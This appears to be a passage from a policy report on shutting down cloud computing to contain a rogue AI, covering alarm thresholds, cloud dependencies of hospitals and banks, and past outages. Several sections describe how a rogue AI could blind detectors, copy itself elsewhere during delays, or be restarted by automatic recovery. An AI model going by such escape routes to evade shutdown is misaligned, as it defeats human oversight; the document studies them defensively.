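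The table also assumes that false alarms coincide only if they fall on the same day. Ye's full formulas include how long a sensor stays faulty, because its vote counts until someone repairs the sensor. If nobody clears a false alarm for a week, a second one at any time that week can complete the vote.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Whether to shut down depends on the harm at stake as well as the probability that the alarm is true. Let p be that probability, B the loss a shutdown would prevent if the emergency is real, and C the collateral damage of the shutdown. On average, shutting down does more good than harm only if p × B > C, or equivalently p > C/B. If B is 100 units of harm and C is 10, the threshold is 10 percent, so the single alarm, at 9 percent, falls just short.

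Forecasters use the same rule to decide when a warning justifies precautions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a governor deciding whether to evacuate a city before a possible hurricane. Some fields weigh the harms slightly differently. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on sorting security alerts, gives a false alarm a weight of 1 and a missed attack a weight of 10, for a threshold of 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1 percent. This formula counts the harm of acting only when the alarm is false. A regional shutdown takes away the hospital's records whether the alarm is true or false, so the forecasters' version fits better.

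B is the loss the shutdown prevents, which may be much smaller than the loss the AI threatens. If the AI threatens a loss of 100 but has an even chance of surviving on home computers, B is only 50 and the threshold doubles to 20 percent.

Having a less harmful option also raises the threshold for a full shutdown. Suppose that suspending the suspect accounts does 0.1 units of harm and prevents half the loss. Suspension is then worthwhile whenever p is above 0.2 percent. A full shutdown does 9.9 more units of harm and prevents 50 more units of loss, so it is better than suspension only when p is above 9.9/50, or about 20 percent. The next table shows the average net benefit of each action under each kind of evidence, in the same invented units.

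| Evidence | Chance the emergency is real | Targeted measure | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9% | +4.4 | −1.0 |
| Two detectors, a tenth of false alarms shared | 49% | +24.6 | +39.5 |
| Two independent detectors | 99.9% | +49.8 | +89.9 |

The amount of loss the targeted measure prevents matters more than how little harm it does. If it prevented 90 percent of the loss, a full shutdown would be better only when the probability of a real emergency was above 99 percent. If it prevented 10 percent, that threshold would fall to 11 percent. In the hospital case, the official doesn't know whether the list of forty machines is complete, so he or she can't tell which threshold applies.

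Experiments with robots show how easily designers can miss the threshold. *RESCUE* (2026) examined monitors that interrupt a robot when it seems to be failing at a task. In one test, the monitor detected 88 percent of failures, but acting on its alarms did more good than harm only if it interrupted no more than 1 percent of successful runs. The designers had aimed for 5 percent without considering the harm from each interruption, and the actual rate was 7.25 percent.

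No comparable calculation yet guides the response to a rogue AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Studies of past outages offer some basis for estimating C, but B concerns an event that has never happened.

### Opponents who can change the odds

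The calculation so far treats the detector's error rates as fixed, as they roughly are for a smoke alarm, but an intelligent opponent can change them. Two independent detectors should produce a joint false alarm once in 100 million days. If someone fakes both signals once in 100,000 days, the chance that a joint alarm is true drops from 99.9 percent to about half. For a good pair of detectors, forgery can therefore be a far greater risk than random error.

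A rogue AI would more likely try to suppress alarms than to fake them. Under a two-of-two rule, it could prevent a shutdown by blinding one detector. Under a one-of-two rule, a forger could cause a shutdown by faking one alarm. A two-of-three rule requires either attacker to compromise two detectors. If the AI can blind the detectors, officials can take little reassurance from their silence when they need it most.

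Stephenson (2025) notes in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* that forecasts typically catch a smaller share of events as the events become more extreme, which is another reason to doubt the 99 percent catch rate. If the detector caught only 10 percent of emergencies and kept the same false alarm rate, about 1 percent of alarms would be real.

### When the stakes have no clear limit

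The decision rule gives odd results when B is enormous. If B is 100 million and C is still 10, the threshold is 1 in 10 million, which is about the chance that an emergency has started on a day when the detector gives no alarm. For any larger B, following the rule means shutting down every day, whether or not the detector gives an alarm. Someone who accepts that conclusion is arguing against running such AI systems at all.

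*Removable Defects* (2026) argues that as the stakes rise, the same detector must move "toward paranoia", accepting more false alarms to miss fewer disasters. It considers this sustainable because the burden of running the detector grows only with the logarithm of the loss. But a detector that has to learn from data also needs labeled examples of fatal events, in numbers proportional to the stakes. No such examples exist for an AI takeover, and simulated ones would work only if the real event resembled them.

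C can grow too. Gruetzemacher says that for the widest class of shutdown, which cuts power and production across society, the threat must exceed a "near certain catastrophic cost". If both B and C might be catastrophic, the decision depends on their ratio, and nobody can estimate either number. An unlimited B would justify any measure, including ones that could destroy the society they were meant to protect. Planners would at least have to set upper and lower limits on both B and C and check whether the decision changes within those limits.

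### The value and the cost of delay

Officials can also wait for more evidence. Suppose a check takes an hour and shows for certain whether the alarm is real. If it is real, the AI has a chance d of spreading beyond reach in that hour, and officials, unable to tell that it had spread, would still shut the region down for no benefit. Waiting avoids a needless shutdown when the alarm is false, which saves (1 − p) × C on average. It loses the benefit of the shutdown when the alarm is real and the AI spreads, which loses p × d × B on average. Waiting is better than shutting down immediately if the first amount is larger.

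With B = 100 and C = 10, an official who thinks the alarm has an even chance of being real should wait only if the risk of losing the AI during the check is below 10 percent. If the alarm is 90 percent likely to be real, that limit falls to about 1 percent. If it is 9 percent likely to be real, waiting is better than an immediate shutdown whatever the risk of losing the AI. Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient and ordering another test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds, one above which a test is worthwhile and one above which to treat without testing. In the shutdown example, the official should act without the check once the alarm is more than 67 percent likely to be real if the risk of losing the AI is 5 percent, or more than 17 percent likely if that risk is 50 percent.

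The case for acting early on weak evidence is that strong evidence may come too late. An AI that hides its activity will produce clear proof only when hiding has failed or no longer matters, and by then it may have copied itself to places nobody can reach. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if the AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Officials can restart a region after a false alarm, but they may never recapture an AI that has spread. A government that mainly fears the worst outcome also has a reason to tolerate more false alarms than one trying to minimize average losses. In Stephenson's example of a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, average losses were lowest when the system gave a warning on 8 percent of harmless days, but extreme monthly losses were lowest at 23 percent.

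The first argument for waiting is that there are ten false alarms for every real one. If each false alarm led to a full shutdown, the ten shutdowns would do 100 units of harm, as much as the one emergency they were meant to prevent. Some of that harm would be permanent, because restarting a region's computers doesn't revive a patient who died while they were off. Restarting is also risky, and *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists hazards during restoration among the effects of spurious activation. After one or two false shutdowns, a government might abandon the mechanism and be unable to use it in a real emergency. A low threshold also helps forgers, who would need to fake only weak evidence to shut down a region. An hour's investigation may be enough to explain the alarm, and suspending accounts limits what the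 AI can do in the meantime.

The disagreement is mainly about d, and Gruetzemacher's scenarios suggest it could vary widely. In one, an AI has just broken free and will soon have backup copies, so an hour's delay could matter a great deal. In another, people lose control gradually over years as they come to depend on AI systems, and an hour's delay would make almost no difference. With the invented figures, a single alarm supports suspending accounts and starting the check. Two alarms that might share a cause support an immediate shutdown only if the AI has more than about a 10 percent chance of getting away during the check, not counting how much the suspensions would slow it.

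Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the widest shutdowns because a false positive would be so severe. But he thinks automatic triggers with extreme thresholds might be useful when people have lost the ability to carry out containment. He also suggests that if nobody can coordinate with the people who control the infrastructure, protocols may need to default to shutdown when no other instructions arrive. Under such a protocol, a communications failure could set off the shutdown even if every detector was working and none had raised an alarm.

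## What hospitals, banks and infrastructure run on shared hardware

The collateral damage of a shutdown, C in the calculation above, depends on which services run on the disabled machines and how long people can manage without them. Financial regulators know the most about this, because they can require banks to report their suppliers. Much less is public about hospitals, utilities and emergency services, so anyone estimating their dependence has to rely mainly on how such systems are usually designed.

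### Who owns the rented machines

Three US companies take most of the world's spending on rented computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26 percent of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft Azure 19 percent and Google Cloud 16 percent, according to figures from the research firm Synergy in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Oracle and Alibaba Cloud came next, at 4 percent each, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). The top three's 61 percent was slightly below their 63 percent a year earlier, as reported in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). But the market grew from $107 billion to $167.7 billion a quarter, so the three together earned about 50 percent more.

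These shares measure money and don't show how many hospitals or power companies use each provider. Much software also runs outside the cloud. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate from Omdia, another research firm, that 36 percent of workloads ran in the cloud in 2025 and another 36 percent ran on companies' own premises. Each provider also divides its customers among many regions, so closing one AWS region would stop only part of what AWS runs.

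### How much of it needs accelerators

Synergy estimates that AI-specific services make up about a third of the cloud market, so a shutdown limited to accelerators might affect roughly that share of cloud spending. The share of programs affected is probably much smaller, because accelerators are expensive and one large model can occupy many of them. Closing a whole region would also stop that region's share of the other two-thirds, which includes databases, websites, payroll and records.

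The mix of AI and ordinary computing differs by provider. CoreWeave, a neocloud with 2 percent of the market, is among the ten largest providers because of its "AI- and GPU-focused services", according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Shutting down a CoreWeave site would therefore stop mostly AI work. AWS rents out both AI accelerators and ordinary servers. Amazon's chief executive said in October 2026 that the company was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 6,200 a day, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). Closing an AWS site could stop a great deal of ordinary software as well as AI work.

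Ordinary software can also depend on accelerators without its users noticing. A hospital's records system may run on general processors but call a language model to summarize a patient's history. If the accelerators stop, a well-designed system shows the record without the summary, but a badly designed one may wait for the summary and never finish loading the page.

### A hospital scan

Suppose a patient with a suspected stroke arrives at a hospital that rents machines in one cloud region for its records, image archive and AI tools. The table lists each step in handling her scan and shows where the process would fail if those machines were shut down.

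| Step | What it runs on | If only accelerators stop | If the whole region stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor orders the scan | Rented general processors | Works | Fails, so the doctor writes the order on paper |
| The scanner takes the images | Computers inside the scanner | Works | Works |
| The archive stores the images and finds earlier ones | Rented general processors | Works | Fails, so new images stay on the scanner and old ones are out of reach |
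| An AI tool flags possible bleeding | Rented accelerators | Fails | Fails |
| A radiologist reads the images and dictates a report | A workstation, with speech recognition that may use accelerators | Reading works, but the radiologist may have to type | The radiologist reads the images at the scanner |
| The report reaches the ward | Rented general processors | Works | Fails, so the radiologist phones |

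Without accelerators, the patient loses an early warning that might have moved her scan to the front of the queue, but the hospital can still treat her in much the usual way. Staff can still scan her if the region is down, but they can't look up what medicines she takes. That matters because the usual clot-dissolving drug for a stroke can cause dangerous bleeding in someone already on blood thinners.

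A hospital that kept its records and archive on its own servers would lose only the AI tool in either case. Neither cloud market shares nor regulators' registers for finance can show how many hospitals have each arrangement.

### Banks and card payments

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, requires them to keep registers of the work they outsource. ECB (2024) counted 59,007 active contracts in the registers as of the end of 2022. Of these, 10,427 were with outside companies and supported functions that the banks classed as critical.

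The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) analyzed the next year's registers and found that nearly all the banks used the cloud for critical functions. Half of the total budget went to only 30 outside providers. About 82 percent of the critical functions that banks had outsourced would be difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, and 95 percent of those would be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. So for about 78 percent of these functions, a bank that lost its supplier would have neither remedy readily available. However, the registers cover replacing a supplier for good, and a bank that could not do that might still get through a day without the supplier.

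How long a bank can keep operating depends on where the break occurs. When a customer taps a card at a pharmacy, the terminal sends a request over a phone or internet line to the pharmacy's payment firm. That firm forwards it through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the customer's bank. The bank checks the balance, estimates the risk of fraud, and sends back an approval, usually within seconds. The banks transfer the money later.

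If only accelerators stopped, the fraud check might fail, and the bank could switch to simpler rules that would let through more fraud or refuse more honest customers. Many fraud models are small enough to run on general processors, and checks that ran there would keep working. If a region containing the bank's systems stopped, the card network could often approve small payments on the bank's behalf. If the region contained the payment firm's systems instead, the shop's terminal would have nowhere to send its requests and could at best approve a few small payments offline.

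Payments can also fail while every bank's computers are working. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, major banks' data centers ran on generators, but telecommunications failures kept customers from reaching them, and shop terminals ran out of battery or lost their connections, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). A shutdown that exempted banks but disabled telecom carriers' machines could have a similar effect.

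The European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial regulators, also decide which technology companies are critical to finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the reliability of financial firms' computer systems, gives them this power. Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers* reports that firms across the EU submitted registers of their technology contracts in April and May 2025. The regulators then assessed how important each provider was to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions and how easily firms could replace it (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025).

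The resulting European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies. They include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as the data center operators Equinix and InterXion, the telecommunications companies Deutsche Telekom and Orange, consultancies such as Accenture, and the financial data company Bloomberg. None of the 19 is mainly an AI developer or a neocloud. This fits the view that disabling accelerators alone would spare most of banking, although the contracts date from spring 2025 and banks may rely more on AI now.

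The law firm Morgan Lewis says in *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) that other providers arguably meet the criteria for the list. It adds that recent global outages, including one on the day the list came out, exposed reliance on companies further down the supply chain.

Britain's list is shorter, with four companies. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud and other critical providers could threaten financial stability (HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties*, 2024). The Treasury has since designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and regulators began overseeing them on July 13, 2026. Regulators can gather information from the companies and make binding rules for them, and the Treasury can add others, with no legal limit on the number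 (UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*).

The main weakness of this regime for planning a shutdown is its narrow scope. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says oversight covers only the services these companies provide to financial firms. A regulator might therefore learn that a cloud region handles a bank's payments but not that it also holds a hospital's records.

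### Power, water and emergency calls

The fastest-reacting parts of an electricity grid don't need the cloud. If a tree falls on a power line, a device in the nearest substation disconnects the line within a fraction of a second, without using any outside computer. Operators usually monitor the grid using servers that the utility owns.

Rented machines are more likely to be used in planning. To prepare for the evening peak, an operator forecasts demand, wind and sunshine, uses scheduling software to decide which power stations should run, and sends them instructions. If accelerators stopped, the operator might lose an AI forecast and use an older statistical one. If the utility rented the scheduling software and the cloud region hosting it stopped, the operator could start from the previous day's schedule and phone the power stations. The power would probably stay on at first, but with less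 margin for a second problem.

The shutdown could cause that second problem. A large group of data centers can draw hundreds of megawatts. If that demand disappeared within seconds, grid operators would have to reduce generation just as quickly, and on-site generators don't help with this.

In a water system, a small controller beside each pump turns it on when the reservoir is low. The controller needs no accelerator or outside connection, but it also reports to a control room. If the reporting software runs in a closed region, the water keeps flowing but nobody in the control room can see a leak or a failed pump. The water company then has to send people to check each site, which works for a day or two if it has enough staff.

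Emergency calls allow less delay. The caller's phone connects through a mobile network to an emergency center, where software looks up the caller's location, finds the nearest free ambulance and sends the address to a screen in the vehicle. If the center rents that software and the cloud region running it shuts down, call takers can still ask for the address, write it on a card and send the ambulance by radio. But if the mobile carrier routes its calls with software in the same region, the call never reaches them. Shutting down only accelerators would do less harm, perhaps removing automatic transcription or translation.

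### Dependence that customers don't see

A hospital that keeps its records on its own servers could still lose access to them if data centers in a distant region shut down. Many organizations use an outside login service to check passwords and decide who may open what. If that service stops, staff who have already logged in can usually continue until their session expires, but staff arriving for the next shift cannot open the records, even though they are undamaged and on site.

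Name lookup can fail in a similar way. Before one computer contacts another, it uses a directory, the domain name system, to turn the other's name into a numerical address. Computers store the answers, often for minutes or hours. If the directory servers for the hospital's systems were in the closed region, those systems might seem normal at first and then fail as the stored answers expired. An official who checked ten minutes after the shutdown might wrongly conclude that the hospital was unaffected.

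The banks' suppliers also use subcontractors. The banks' contracts in the ECB registers had four subcontractors on average, and 67 percent of contracts passed work to outside companies. Among contracts that banks had made with companies in their own group, 52 percent did.

A bank that has never signed a contract with AWS could easily depend on it through its suppliers. As a simplified example, suppose a service depends on five companies, a main supplier and four subcontractors, and each has a 26 percent chance of running on AWS, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.74^5, or about 78 percent. If each company has only a 36 percent chance of using the cloud at all, matching Omdia's estimate for workloads, and a 26 percent chance of using AWS if it does, the result falls to about 39 percent.

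Small banks often share suppliers too. The European Supervisory Authorities received 3,383 reports of major technology incidents at EU financial firms in 2025, and 29 percent of the reported incidents began with a failure at another company. Each affected firm files its own report, so several reports can describe the same event. Small banks in the same group tend to use the same infrastructure, and the regulators note that one failure there can produce dozens of reports.

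Backup sites give only limited protection against a mass shutdown. A customer that keeps a second copy of its systems in another region of the same cloud can survive a fire or flood at the first site. But the two regions may rely on the same login service and control plane, and an order that closed both regions would disable the backup along with the original. Even if the second region stayed open, it might not have enough machines for all the customers displaced from the first. A backup with a different provider avoids the shared control plane, but the customer must then pay to keep its software working on two systems.

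A shutdown order in one country can also stop services in another. In the ECB's registers, the share of critical technology contracts with outside providers in non-EU countries rose from 22 to 27 percent in a year. In a survey by Proton, 74 percent of respondents worried about losing access to services, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Proton, which sells European alternatives to American online services, has an interest in that result, and its survey measured worry rather than dependence.

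### Companies that work through AI models

Businesses now use AI models heavily. IT Masters Mag reports that more than 2,600 customers of Google's Gemini Enterprise each used at least 100 billion tokens in the 12 months to autumn 2026, and about 75 used at least 10 trillion. A token is usually a short word or part of a longer one. A hundred billion tokens a year is about 270 million a day, far more than a company's staff could read. But these figures don't show whether companies use the models for work that could wait a week for them to return, such as drafting advertisements, or for work that couldn't, such as sorting urgent messages from patients.

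There is less evidence about what companies would do without their models. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who warns that suddenly losing a model could disrupt workflows "overnight" and advises companies to have an alternative ready. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller firms are at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. He advises companies to list every process that uses a model.

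Switching to another model helps when a developer withdraws a product, as Anthropic did with two in June 2026. It would not help if a shutdown disabled accelerators generally, because the other model would stop too. A company would then need people who still knew how to do the work, or a small model that could run on the company's general-purpose machines. Even a partial shutdown might overload the remaining models if everyone switched to them at once.

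Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of organizations had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time, compared with the 60 percent it had forecast. This is the closest thing to a measurement of preparedness, but the survey asked about stopping an agent on purpose, and a company that can do that may still be unable to work without it. The two abilities are related because an agent that stops suddenly can leave a job half done. For example, it might have ordered a pharmacy's stock without recording the order. A company that has never practiced stopping its agents is less likely to know where to look for such gaps.

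### What the registers leave out

Even in finance, the registers have gaps. *A Practitioner's Guide to IT Outsourcing*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that banks have to list subcontractors only for critical or important arrangements. It also reports that slightly more than 51 percent of the large banks' cloud contracts support such functions, so the chain of subcontractors may go unrecorded for nearly half of the contracts. This matters more because banks don't always know in advance which functions are critical. A shared login service, for example, can seem unimportant until it stops working.

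EU guidelines from September 2026 extend supplier rules to services other than technology. They exclude clearing and settlement, payment networks, and messaging systems like SWIFT, which banks use to send one another payment instructions (Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing*, 2026). Central banks oversee many of these systems separately, but someone tracing a card payment through the supplier registers would lose it between the shop's payment firm and the customer's bank.

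The European regulators also plan to combine the registers with their incident reports, to see which failures began at a critical provider. The combined data would help show which contracts matter most in practice, but would still mostly describe failures at one provider at a time.

A contract names the supplier of a service but doesn't show how soon someone would be hurt if the service stopped. For an official deciding whether to close a region, this is the most serious omission. If a company's payroll service and the software that dispatches ambulances both stop on the third of the month, the payroll outage may harm nobody until the end of the month, while the first ambulance could be late within minutes. Contracts also don't show whether staff have a paper procedure that works, or which building the machines are in.

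## What stopped when cloud regions failed

Records of past outages show what people lose when shared computing stops more directly than contracts do. The provider usually publishes a timeline afterwards, and journalists report which banks, courts and hospitals had trouble. But providers are describing their own mistakes, and they measure failed requests more often than harm to people. A deliberate shutdown of the same size would probably last longer, because engineers would not be free to restore service at once.

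### A missing address in Virginia

Late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region lost contact with DynamoDB, a database service that many customers and many of AWS's own systems use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find one another. Several copies of a program keep DynamoDB's entries up to date. One copy ran unusually slowly and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. A second copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted that set even though it was now in use. This left DynamoDB's regional name with no address, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

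The fault spread to the software that manages AWS's physical servers. This software holds a lease on each server, which it renews by checking in every few minutes. Those checks depend on DynamoDB, so they failed and the leases gradually lapsed. Virtual machines that customers had already started kept running, but customers couldn't start new ones on a server without a lease.

Engineers restored the address after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Customers couldn't start new machines normally until about 14 hours after the outage began, and some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, waited more than 28 hours.

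Customers outside Virginia were affected too, and some kinds of login to AWS's management website failed in other regions. Redshift users around the world whose accounts relied on AWS's login service couldn't run queries for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift contact Virginia from every region. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account check then blocked legitimate customers from reporting problems.

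The messaging app Signal and Amazon's own video and music services were down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). Companies that ran their phone lines on an AWS service also lost calls, and some callers heard a busy tone or silence.

A rogue agent already running in Virginia could have continued throughout the outage. AWS might also have found it harder to stop, because a server whose lease had lapsed needed a new one before its machines could change state, which presumably includes shutting down. Breaking the control plane is therefore a poor way to stop an AI, and it may disable the most precise tool for stopping one.

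### One update in every Google region

Google's outage of June 12, 2025, began in Service Control, the part of its control plane that checks requests against customers' quotas and other policies. Google had installed new code for it two weeks earlier, one region at a time, so that any fault would appear in one region first. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did during the rollout.

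According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy containing blank fields was then entered, and Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

The code had an off switch, a "red-button" for that type of policy, according to the copy of Google's report that Ventrata, a Google customer, posted. Google bypassed the faulty check, and most regions recovered within two hours. The last, us-central1, took about three because its policy database became overloaded (TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025)). The status updates in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) show that customers still had trouble with individual products where Service Control was working again.

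BTW Media's *One policy every region* reports that the main failure did not directly affect streaming and rented machines that were already running, but other companies' services did fail. Cloudflare runs its own worldwide network, yet its login product, part of its storage and its AI service had problems because they depended on Google (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Providers send some changes everywhere at once because a customer's permissions and spending limits have to be the same in every region. Otherwise, an intruder could use a revoked login wherever the change hadn't arrived. Slower updates would have given Google time to notice the blank fields, but they would also give a rogue agent more time to use a stolen account after the provider had suspended it.

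A smaller outage at Cloudflare in February 2026 is closer to an accidental shutdown order. A cleanup job meant to remove customers' own unused address ranges treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all the customers' ranges. It withdrew about 1,100 before engineers reversed the change, according to Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*. Service took six hours to recover. A shutdown tool that treated an empty list of targets as "every machine" would fail in the same way, even if the order had valid signatures.

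Equipment that is already running can also fail when it loses its control plane. On September 30, 2026, some gateways linking customers' own networks to Microsoft's Azure couldn't fetch the configuration they needed from Azure (Microsoft, *Azure status history*, 2026).

### Power cuts, fire and drones

The closest precedent for switching off a large site without warning is an accident in London on October 20, 2026. Google's London region has three zones, which are separate sites meant to fail independently. A cable fault cut the only power feed in use at one of them. A second feed was disconnected for repairs but still live on the utility's side. The backup controllers measured voltage on that side, registered the building as powered and didn't start the generators (Google Cloud (2026)). Two controllers ran side by side for safety, but both used the same sensors and logic, so both failed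 in the same way. The batteries ran out within minutes.

Most workloads were back 6 hours and 8 minutes after one of Google Cloud's three London zones failed. During the outage, Revolut, a digital bank, had trouble with cash withdrawals and transfers, and customers of Lloyds and HSBC reported problems (Khaleej Times' *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026)). The failure disrupted Revolut's card payments across Europe, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). The video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales was down all morning, and a family vegetable-box firm couldn't download its orders (IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026)). The Criminal Bar Association warned that barristers could not proceed with trials (Geo News' *Google Cloud outage* (2026)). Google found no effect on its services outside the London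 region, although the other two London zones had errors and delays.

Even a planned, partial shutdown can spread. In March 2026 the cloud provider Nebius announced that it would stop certain workloads while a supplier worked on the power system. Power then failed unexpectedly, several times over several hours, on racks that ran the region's network and shared control plane (Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026)). An official who ordered a provider to cut power to a few racks would face the same risk if the provider's record of what those racks supported was out of date.

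In September 2025 a battery fire at a state data center in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 government systems offline, including online public documents, mobile identity cards and postal banking. The fire directly damaged fewer than a hundred of them. Staff switched off the others because the cooling had failed and the servers might have overheated. Restoring everything took weeks, and the fire destroyed a file store for civil servants that had no copy elsewhere.

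Destroying a data center is the least reversible form of shutdown and the one with the thinnest public record. In March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drone strikes cut the power and did lasting damage at AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Haranas quotes AWS as saying that the strikes caused structural damage and that firefighting caused water damage. Drone activity disrupted the sites again weeks later, and customers had to move their work to other AWS data centers. As of July 2026, AWS's list of public post-event summaries had none for the strikes, so there is no official timeline of what stopped or how long recovery took.

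### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

A larger outage began on November 12, 2026, though no building lost power. Users of Microsoft 365, which includes the Outlook email program, started losing access to their mailboxes. The outage affected 74 countries and territories, according to outage-tracking figures that CityNews cites.

The fault was in gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them to the email system. An update in July had introduced a defect that had no noticeable effect for more than three months. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that together triggered it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. As servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then froze too. In less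 than two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateway's servers had stopped responding, and the barriers that should have contained the failure didn't work (IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*). The main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

In Britain, police forces couldn't receive crime reports online, and some health service staff switched to paper records. The National Pharmacy Association warned that some patients might get their prescriptions late because the outage had affected health service email. Emergency phone lines stayed open (LBC's *Microsoft gradually restores services after major global outage*), and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. The government's cyber minister said the outage mainly affected back-office work, with "limited reports" of harm to frontline services (Hall, in *Microsoft ‘deeply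 sorry’ for disruption caused by major global outage*). A large trade union told reporters that the impact on health care was serious. Neither the minister nor the union said how many patients were affected.

This outage hit email hardest. An order that closed whole cloud regions could stop patient records, image archives and login services together, so the minister's view is no reassurance about a mass shutdown.

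### Why machines don't all come back together

Google's London timeline shows how little of an outage may be due to the original fault. The zone was without power for 80 minutes. Recovery took another 4 hours and 48 minutes, in roughly this order (British time):

1. At 8:20 a.m. power returned to the data halls, and staff reset and tested the backup generator controls.
2. Between 8:40 and 8:45 the management software began rescheduling jobs and the network equipment came back.
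3. At 8:50 the storage devices began repairing themselves, because they had lost power while in use. Engineers held other services back so as not to make this worse.
4. At 11:13 enough storage was ready for engineers to prepare for customers' traffic.
5. At 11:45 they began letting traffic in gradually, so that the backlog of jobs could clear.
6. At 1:08 p.m. 99.5 percent of rented machines were healthy.

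The slowest step was making the data consistent again. A storage device that stops in the middle of a write may hold a mix of new and old data. If a hospital's database started before the device had corrected this, it might give doctors a wrong record, which can be worse than none.

Queues cause a different problem, because a backlog of recovery work can itself prevent recovery. When DynamoDB returned in Virginia, AWS's management software had to renew the leases on a huge number of servers. Leases timed out before the work could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines. A backlog of network settings then left new machines running but unable to connect, which caused an automatic health check to remove healthy equipment from service.

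Microsoft's returning servers froze again under the traffic that had built up. Each had to leave service, restart, receive the corrected software, restart again and rejoin the others (El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026)). After an earlier Azure outage, in October 2025, Microsoft restored traffic slowly to avoid overloading the services behind it (Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025)).

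Petrie's chip licenses could cause the same kind of rush after a regional power cut. A licensing authority would have to admit requests in batches and decide who goes first. If its staff had to log in through a cloud service that was waiting for licenses, they couldn't start processing requests.

Cooling has to recover before the servers do, because servers produce heat as soon as they run. In May 2026, lightning disrupted the cooling in an Azure region in the western United States, and rising temperatures forced shutdowns in two zones. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reproduces a tracking firm's figure of 22 hours and 6 minutes for the outage. In July 2026, a cooling failure in one of Google's European zones interrupted three services for 14 hours and 55 minutes (Google Cloud, 2026).

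### A shutdown meant to last ten minutes

Suppose the official orders the hospital's region off for ten minutes, to stop the agent and then restore the patient records. If the order cuts the power, the London outage suggests that the hospital would wait for hours. Storage repair alone held up traffic there for more than two hours. The repair was needed because the power stopped suddenly, so a shorter cut would probably have required much the same work. A well-rehearsed crew might be faster, but London lost only one of its three zones, and a whole region would have more storage to repair and no working zone nearby.

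An orderly shutdown, in which programs save their work and close, would avoid most of the storage repair. But it would take longer and warn the agent, which could use the time to copy itself elsewhere.

Withdrawing permission might do less damage than cutting power for a stop this short. The leases in Virginia lapsed slowly, so a ten-minute loss of contact would have left far fewer to renew than a two-and-a-half-hour loss. Storage and ordinary servers would stay on if the order blocked only accelerators, but the agent could still keep any programs it had on general processors.

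Automatic recovery is a harder problem because it could restart a rogue agent. In London the management software began rescheduling jobs 20 minutes after the power returned, and it would presumably have included the agent's jobs. Google also routed some new data-processing jobs away from the failed zone within about a minute. If an order closed only one zone, the same feature might restart the agent in another zone. Engineers would have to turn off these features before the shutdown and check each workload before letting it restart, so the hospital would lose automatic recovery too. Ten minutes is long enough to interrupt an AI, but these records contain no evidence that a region could be both checked and working again soon afterwards.

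### Customers with a second site

In a failover, a customer's systems switch to a backup copy. The London outage is a good test of failover because Google reported separately on customers who kept everything in the failed zone and customers who had copies in several zones.

| Google service | Everything in the failed zone | Copies in several zones |
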